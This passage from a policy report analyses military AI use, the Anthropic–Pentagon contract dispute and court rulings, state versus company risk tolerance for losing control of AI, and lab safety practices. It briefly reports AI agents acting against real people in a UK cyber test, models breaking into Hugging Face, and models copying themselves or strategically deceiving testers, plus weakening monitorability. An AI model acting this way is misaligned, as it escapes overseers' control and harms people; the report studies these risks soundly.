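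Officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation when aircraft were already in the air and armed troops were preparing to board. One source said the mistake "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China might only have protested a boarding. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not comment. If their account is right, an unreliable answer in a familiar format was enough to cause this, even without a misaligned or disobedient model, because the military had no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

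### Can military traditions make up for this?

Defenders of military AI can point out that armed forces have long handled dangerous machines. They test weapons, train operators and hold commanders responsible for what their units do. Few software companies can match this. Congress created an independent office in 1983 to test major weapons under realistic conditions, and the Barrier Removal Board can't waive it because it exists by statute. The last-minute check on the Chinese ship also shows that military caution can work.

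Militaries can hold very senior officers responsible for accidents. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, partly because the crew didn't understand its touchscreen steering controls, and ten sailors died. The Navy dismissed the admiral in charge of the fleet and decided to bring back physical throttles. AI companies rarely treat their executives so harshly after an accident.

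But these traditions weaken when commanders are in a hurry. GAO found that in June 2017, two months before the collision, 37% of the combat certifications for the crews of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired. The fleet kept sending the ships to sea because it had so many missions.

An accident in 1967 shows what could happen when a board can waive safety rules. Crews on the aircraft carrier *Forrestal*, off Vietnam, were meant to plug in each rocket launcher only at the catapult, just before take-off. This sometimes delayed missions, so a board of officers on the ship let them do it earlier, while the planes were still parked. The board relied on a safety pin to prevent an accidental launch. Investigators concluded that the wind had probably pulled out a pin, and that a surge of electricity then fired a rocket across the deck. The fire killed 134 people. The Navy later set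 up a permanent board to review the safety of weapons with explosives.

Testing has also missed faults in automated weapons. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. The Patriot was a mature system, but a Pentagon science board found that it was poorly suited to the crowded skies over Iraq and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

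The traditions are also losing resources. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the independent testing office from 94 people to 46. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's first big AI targeting project, said after the school strike that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people to do the work even in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

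Military traditions would therefore protect best against accidents with missiles and armed drones, which engineers can test against a fixed design. They offer much less protection when an analyst relies on a chatbot that the vendor replaces every few months and that no weapons rule covers. The Pentagon could narrow this gap by testing any model used in a targeting decision as strictly as it tests the weapon, but its own 30-day deadline would then be very hard to meet.

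## Can a company keep its own safety limits when a government wants them removed?

A developer that thinks its model is unfit for some military task can forbid that task in its contract. Anthropic did this for two uses of Claude, and in early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make the company lift the bans.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave other customers, and by January 2026 these allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility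 clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for a clause that would allow it and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Such a clause prevents the vendor from adding limits beyond those in the law. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

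On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

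The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he signed formal designations under two laws. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

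Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the memo that justified the designation. The memo, dated March 2, called Anthropic a "hostile party". On March 4, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the two laws to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function.

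On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on the older law. She reasoned that an adversary acts covertly, while Anthropic had openly argued over contract terms. The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, and she found no sign that Hegseth had done so. The government's lawyers conceded that he had no statutory basis for telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its speech and giving the company no chance to respond first. The Pentagon had worked under the two prohibitions for two years, and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors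 and the designation under the 2010 law, but she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another vendor.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on the 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

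An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin gave this incident much less weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use.

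Anthropic pointed out that it can't reach or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Anthropic's good intentions didn't help either, because the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been upfront about its limits. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being called a national security threat. Her reading seems the better one for a law about sabotage, though the words "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" give the majority's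 reading some support.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply chains | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one designation | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems, including through contractors |

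The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible on the statutes, but they are hard to reconcile on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which rests on the timeline. Anthropic had called for AI safeguards since its founding, and Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the clause.

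This is decent evidence that the contract dispute alone would have led the Pentagon to drop Claude. But the dispute doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to drop Claude too. Lin was judging those wider measures, and retaliation explains them much better. The government could have had both motives.

In December 2026, other agencies can still buy Claude, and defence contractors can use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon. Neither ruling is secure. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably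 agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported after Lin's decision that the government was expected to appeal.

### The case for letting officials decide

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The appeals court's majority relied on this idea when it wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that can forbid one lawful use can forbid others, and many people who liked Anthropic's two limits would object if another company refused to let its model help defend an ally.

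Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on. Thayer works for a think tank aligned with Trump and filed a brief for the government, but the worry is reasonable, because a commander needs to know before a battle whether a model will refuse an order.

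But this argument applies better to restrictions trained into a model than to a clause in a contract. Lin found that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce the two prohibitions by technical means, so a breach of the contract wouldn't have made Claude shut down in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon could also buy from someone else if it found the terms intolerable, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

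Another weakness of an "any lawful use" clause is that the executive branch has a lot of influence over what counts as lawful. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons, by itself. Government lawyers also interpret surveillance law, sometimes in secret. The clause also lets the military operate wherever Congress hasn't yet set limits, even though elected officials may be the right people to set them.

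### The case for letting the developer decide

Anthropic's strongest argument was about reliability. In an email on January 15, Amodei wrote that the company's limits came from knowing "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and not from doubts about the Pentagon's military expertise. This argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, because the company that trained a model has usually seen it make thousands of strange mistakes that a customer hasn't.

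The Pentagon's defenders relied on the same facts about AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Rao called it a "fundamental black box". They treated its unpredictability and opacity as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but these are at least as good a reason not to let the model fire a weapon by itself.

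But an objection based on unreliability should lapse once the system becomes reliable. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it and knows far more about combat than Anthropic does. If its tests showed that a model made fewer deadly errors than soldiers do, Anthropic would need a different objection. A contract could lift the prohibition once a model passes tests that both sides have agreed on.

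Concerns about reliability do less to justify the limit on surveillance. Anthropic did argue that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main point was that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written for. A perfectly reliable model could still help a government watch its critics. Whether to allow such surveillance is a political judgement, and building the model gives a company no special authority to make it for the country. The company can still decline to take part, as a private business normally may.

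The two contract clauses would also have done little against loss of control. They restricted what people could ask of Claude, and Anthropic had no way to check whether anyone complied. The majority's reasoning about training matters more for that danger. If teaching a model to refuse certain requests counts as manipulating it, ordinary alignment work can make a developer a supply-chain risk. Every leading lab does such work, so the secretary could choose which of them to designate. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns of this kind of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A cautious vendor might respond by training fewer refusals into its military models.

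### What the rival labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but bar it from letting them direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

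The weapons clause adds little to what Directive 3000.09 already requires. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the two sides signed it, so a looser directive wouldn't loosen the contract. If that reading is correct, the clause could become valuable once Hegseth revises the directive.

OpenAI also kept some technical control. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them and involves staff with security clearances. Amodei called this layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he wasn't a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the work. In principle, software that can block a request is a stronger safeguard than a prohibition Anthropic couldn't enforce. The software also gives OpenAI a more direct way to "deny" the Pentagon a function than Anthropic ever had. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the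 2018 law, the Pentagon could designate OpenAI too if they had a dispute.

In April 2026, Google reached a classified agreement that lets the government use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information, a technology news site. The reported text says the AI isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, so the limits are closer to a statement of intent than a prohibition.

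xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems even before Anthropic's deadline, according to press reports in February. Those reports mentioned no exceptions of the company's own.

Hegseth could therefore truthfully tell Amodei that he had alternatives. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to compel one of the companies. Each lab had a reason to give way before the others did, similar to the one that leads labs to shorten safety testing. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

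### What a refusal costs

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most about $100 million a year, roughly 0.3% of the company's annualised revenue in April 2026. A company can give up that much revenue on principle and still pay for its data centres.

The government's main leverage was its influence over Anthropic's other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the measures, and one partner moved a contract for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model. Anthropic told the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was seeking the court's protection, so it had a reason to estimate high, but even $3 billion would be 30 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Lin blocked the order to contractors, which protected the income that had allowed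 Anthropic to afford its refusal.

The government also needed Anthropic. It gave itself months to remove Claude, and by April White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model. A lab with the best model in an important field keeps some bargaining power even with a customer that has publicly denounced it, but it may lose that power within months, when a rival catches up.

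Suppose a government paid 70% of a lab's costs. If the lab refused a demand, the government could decline to renew the contract, and wouldn't need a boycott, a designation or the Defense Production Act. The lab would then have to replace most of its income within weeks or lay off much of its staff, while still owing rent on its multi-year leases for computing power.

The courts would also offer less help to a lab that depends on government money. Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic's victory in California concerned measures that went far beyond that choice. A contractor can sue if an agency drops it for criticising the government, but judges give officials more leeway when the government is acting as a customer. Lin declined to apply that test, which is more lenient to the government, because the government had used its power over the whole market,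 although she thought Anthropic's claim would have succeeded under it anyway. Anthropic had commercial revenue while it waited 17 days for a temporary order and more than five months for Lin's final ruling, but a lab without that income might have to settle before a court ruled.

A dependent lab could still tell officials what its model does badly, and officials who want working weapons have good reason to listen. That would help make autonomous weapons more reliable, since the developer and the soldier mostly want the same thing. It would do much less to prevent mass surveillance, which a reliable model makes more dangerous. Congress could prohibit either use by statute, and the statute would bind the Pentagon even under an "any lawful use" contract, whoever was paying the lab.

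## Do states care more or less than companies about losing control of AI?

A government that can overrule a developer's limits also decides how much risk of losing control of AI is acceptable. In principle, it should accept less risk than a company would, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does, whereas a state bears the losses of all its citizens. Neither bears the losses of foreigners. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so an American government that counted only its own citizens would ignore about 96% of the deaths in a disaster that struck everywhere equally.

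### How a rival changes the calculation

Suppose whoever is paying for a powerful new AI system has to choose between going ahead and stopping. Going ahead carries a probability p of a disaster that would cost the payer L. If there is no disaster, the payer gains G. If the payer stops, a rival builds the system instead, and that costs the payer R. On average, going ahead is worth (1 − p)G − pL and stopping is worth −R, so the payer should go ahead if

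p < (G + R)/(G + L).

The figures below are invented and are in trillions of dollars. American regulators have valued a life at about $13 million, so a loss of 500 corresponds to roughly 38 million deaths.

| Payer | G | L | R | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with no rival | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| State with no rival | 5 | 500 | 0 | 1% |
| State that fears a rival | 5 | 500 | 100 | 21% |
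| Company that fears a rival | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |

Without a rival, the state is far more careful than the company. Fear of a rival removes most of that extra caution, raising the highest risk the state would accept from 1% to 21%. Companies fear rivals too, so the fairest comparison is with a company that also fears one, and that company would accept even more risk than the state. If it expects a rival's success to bankrupt it, R equals L and it should accept any risk, because it has nothing left to lose. The state would still be taking a terrible gamble, because a 21% risk is about a one-in-five chance of 38 million deaths.

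The formula assumes that the rival's system is safe. If that system has a probability q of causing the same disaster, the payer's expected loss from stopping is (1 − q)R + qL. With q at 20%, the highest risk of disaster the frightened state would accept rises from 21% to 37%. As the possible disaster gets worse, this limit moves towards q, so a state that fears extinction should go ahead only if its own programme is safer than its rival's. Most governments probably believe their own programme is safer, and if they all act on that belief, they will all go ahead.

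The assumption matters most for the worst disasters. If the rival's system were certain to be safe, raising L from 500 to 10,000 would bring the frightened state's limit back down to 1%. The effect would be similar if the rival would stop when the state did, because R would then be zero.

Real decisions are more complicated, partly because a leader may not share the state's losses. A president who gambles and fails may lose only an election, while a company founder who expects AI to kill everyone has a personal reason to be careful that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Nobody has a good estimate of p either, so a funder who wants to go ahead can easily settle on a low one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed tests of the abilities a model would need to escape human control and scored how well each test measured its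 intended target. It judged the plausibility of loss of control to be weak on this evidence, but attributed that to immature testing rather than low risk.

### What American officials test for

The US government's main civilian tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. *U.S. to evaluate upcoming models* reports that a group CAISI oversees tests models for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks and for help with chemical weapons, a list that doesn't include loss of control.

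Both CAISI's tests and the NSA's classified ones measure hacking skill, which is partly relevant to loss of control because a model that can break into a well-defended network may also be able to break out of one. But testing what a model could do for an attacker doesn't show whether it would do the same thing unprompted. That requires other experiments, such as giving the model a chance to disable its own monitoring and seeing what it does.

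Congress addressed highly capable AI more directly in the annual defence law it passed in December 2025. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence. It must also assess how such systems would affect commanders' oversight, including whether people could override them by technical or other means.

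The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part, which could be the most informative official American document on the subject. But the section gives the committee no power to stop or delay a system, and its guardrails are meant to preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical". The committee must also study whether America's adversaries are pursuing general intelligence. An alarming answer would raise R, and could easily persuade the same officials to hurry. The arrangement expires at the end of 2027.

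*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by 2028. In a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the law and note that many are meant to speed up adoption.

American officials don't agree on how much control matters. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy treats delay as the greater danger. The president's June 2026 memorandum requires AI that officials can monitor and correct. The Commerce Department's testers concentrate on misuse. The steering committee that has to reconcile these positions includes the under secretary whose team removes barriers to fast deployment.

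### Britain's institute

Britain has probably done more than any other government to study loss of control. Its AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models before release and publishes much of what it finds. The department had planned to give the institute £60 million a year for four years from April 2026. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spends that over the same four years, its budget will rise by half, to £90 million a year. Only part of this goes on loss of control, since the institute also studies hacking and biological weapons.

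The institute also funds outside alignment researchers through the Alignment Project, which awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, with grants of up to £1 million each. OpenAI, which builds the kind of AI this research is about, gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. With so many funders, OpenAI would struggle to steer the research, but a government that wanted more independence could have covered OpenAI's share with less than a tenth of the institute's yearly budget.

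The institute has published findings that are uncomfortable for the companies it relies on for access. In November 2026 it said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and found no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Two days later its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than expected.

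A government laboratory can lose control of an AI agent, just as a company can. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute publicly disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. The institute then stopped its riskiest tests until it had tightened its security.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up the institute's warnings on November 30 and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Under it, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check their work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, calls the compact a priority for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and announces a cabinet committee on AI under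 Burnham.

For now Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and work with the institute. In the same announcement he promised a binding bill, with fines and a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, but it covers the cyber defences of essential services and wouldn't require developers to show that they can control their models.

Britain also has less to lose from caution than the United States does. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and no British-owned lab is at the frontier. Britain has a small G in the formula and little hope of winning the race itself, but it would still suffer in a disaster that began in California. It is much harder to know whether Britain would publish the same warnings about a model its own taxpayers had paid for.

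### What Chinese officials say and do

China's most detailed guidance on AI risk comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main internet and AI regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses the second version of TC260's framework, published in September 2025. The framework recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. An emergency stop is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system hasn't already copied itself elsewhere.

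The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) describes AI as starting to accelerate its own improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will escape human prediction and control. Burnham said something similar two months later. But the framework also makes promoting innovation the top priority.

Neither version is legally binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, and it has already done so for labels on AI-generated content. But they found that control of politically sensitive content had driven most of China's binding AI rules, and that in practice the government gave development more weight than risk. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law, the new clause on AI added no legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia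 AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The same issue reports that new official guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

State-backed researchers in China have begun to test for loss of control, which is not on CAISI's published list. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and self-awareness in models (*AI Safety in China #26*).

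In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested recent models for several dangers, including copying themselves and strategically deceiving people. None crossed a red line, although some reasoning models crossed a yellow one. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the aim of China's policy had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, which he called a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025).

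China's counterpart to Britain's institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as an important sign of how Chinese thinking is changing, but its authority within the government is unclear.

Other parts of the Chinese system are less worried. *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

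The most sceptical account is Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. It found that regulators focused mainly on content, and thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support. It also reported that Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. Several people at the conference argued that American chip restrictions made this worse by leaving labs with less computing power for tests. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but a lab short of chips probably will put training ahead of testing.

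TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI two months after that conference, so Asia Society may have underestimated the regulators' interest. But the sceptics' view still fits China's laws better than TC260's view does. A standards committee can write about human control without the consent of the ministries that want AI used throughout the economy, but it would need their cooperation to stop a lab from training a model.

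### What the companies have promised and spent

The leading companies wrote about loss of control before most governments did. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that some companies have committed in their safety frameworks to testing for abilities that could help a model "undermine human control", a phrase from Google DeepMind's framework. Google DeepMind has proposed automatically monitoring a model's written reasoning as an early safeguard. The weakening that the British researchers reported directly affects this kind of safeguard.

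Companies differ a great deal in how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, partly for its technical research and relatively well-established framework, and judged OpenAI best at assessing risks. It gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Anthropic faced commercial competition just as those three did, so the type of funder explains only part of how careful a lab is. The institute's reviewers also found that even the leading labs had weakened their promises to pause, so a good grade shows only how a lab compares with the others.

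In early 2026, Concordia AI's monitoring found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated (*AI Safety in China*), which suggests that developers have been quicker to deal with misuse. This is roughly what one would expect given the pressures on developers. Governments test for misuse and newspapers report it, but nobody complains about a model that might one day evade its developers until that happens.

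Companies seldom publish what they spend on alignment research, and their promises aren't a reliable guide to it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. The press later reported that the team received far less than that, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. The costly monitoring that OpenAI added after its models broke into Hugging Face is stronger evidence of concern.

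The companies have also given more to causes closer to misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to HM Treasury. That is over 35 times OpenAI's contribution to the alignment fund, though the comparison overstates the difference because running a model costs its owner less than the listed price.

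### The proposal for capability limits

On November 30, 2026, the day of Burnham's speech, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

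An agreement like this needs a measure of ability that every lab accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester records the probability the model gave to each word that came next, takes the geometric average and divides 1 by the result. A model that gives the correct words an average probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and gives a single number. However, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues showed in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, so beating people on this measure doesn't in itself make a model dangerous.

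Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is especially important because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. A lab could also cheat by training a model to predict the test texts badly.

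Kaplan objects to the proposal's choice of measure, and a mixture of tests might answer those objections. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because a lab that exceeded a limit early would gain an advantage over those that kept to it. Altman and Brockman have named a condition under which they would stop, which no government building or buying frontier AI has done. But they gave up nothing by saying so, and OpenAI's two-week pause in August is better evidence of what the company will sacrifice.

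### Who has done more?

In public statements, Britain's government and the heads of the leading labs seem about equally worried about losing control of AI. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, uses similar language, but it represents only part of the Chinese state. These statements are weak evidence of how anyone would act, because a government or company can call for a joint limit without giving up anything until the others agree.

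Spending is harder to compare. Britain's £90 million a year is a substantial research budget, and unlike a company's promise, it appears in published plans. But it is tiny compared with the $745 billion that four American companies were expected to invest in 2026. A lab that put 1% of a $10 billion computing budget into alignment would spend about as much as the whole British institute. Some labs may well do so, but outsiders can't tell without published accounts.

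Governments are ahead of companies on binding rules, because only governments can make them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* identifies two examples. California requires developers of frontier AI to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. The European Union's code of practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce. Neither California nor the European Union pays for a frontier programme or expects to use one in a war. The American and Chinese governments might do either, but they have not imposed a comparable duty on developers at the national level.

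The evidence doesn't show that states care more than companies about losing control of AI, or less. A better predictor of a government's concern seems to be how much it thinks it would lose if a rival won the AI race. This fits the formula, but it rests on a handful of governments that differ in many other ways. For example, Britain had an unusually strong group of AI safety researchers before it had an AI safety institute, and the Trump administration dislikes regulation even in fields where there is no race.

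This is still a bad sign for the safety of a state-funded programme. A government would be most likely to take over the funding of frontier AI because it feared a rival, and in the example a government with that fear accepts a 21% risk. The states as cautious as Britain, which accepts 1%, would mainly be those with no reason to pay.

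## How do labs funded by conviction handle safety?

Private believers could also replace investors, which in theory would let a lab take the time to be careful. Three labs offer some evidence on whether this happens. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no product to sell. DeepSeek ran for almost three years on money from its founder's hedge fund. Elon Musk's xAI has customers, but in 2025 it spent about three dollars for every dollar it earned. OpenAI began on donations and now depends on investors and customers, so it makes a useful comparison.

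| | SSI | xAI | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can outvote the founder | Not public | Nobody | Nobody | The board, which tried in 2023 and failed |
| Published safety framework | None by late 2025 | Yes | None by late 2025 | Yes |
| Outside tests | None known | US government, under a 2026 agreement | Anyone, since the weights are public | Several groups, often before release |
| What it discloses | A few statements and interviews | Safety reports, sometimes late | Weights and technical reports | Safety reports, with gaps |
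| After an incident | No known incident | Some fast fixes, some partial ones | Closed a data leak quickly | Withdrew a model in 2025, paused training in 2026 |

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They promised a business model "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) pointed out that the founders didn't explain how the company would pay its bills or give its investors a return. They also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Outsiders can't check that promise because they can't measure the company's capabilities or its safety.

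SSI's first $1 billion came from venture capital firms, and by March 2025 investors valued the company at $30 billion, though it had about 20 employees and no revenue. These investors have agreed to wait for a return, but they still expect one, and those who bought in at $30 billion will make money only if SSI becomes worth more than that. Sutskever seems to believe in the project, since in 2025 he turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive.

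In November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how SSI would make money. Sutskever replied that the company was focusing on research and that the answer would become clear. SSI's original plan was a "straight shot", which means building superintelligence without selling weaker models along the way. Asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever said "maybe". He still saw merit in it, because he thought competing in the market forces companies to make difficult trade-offs.

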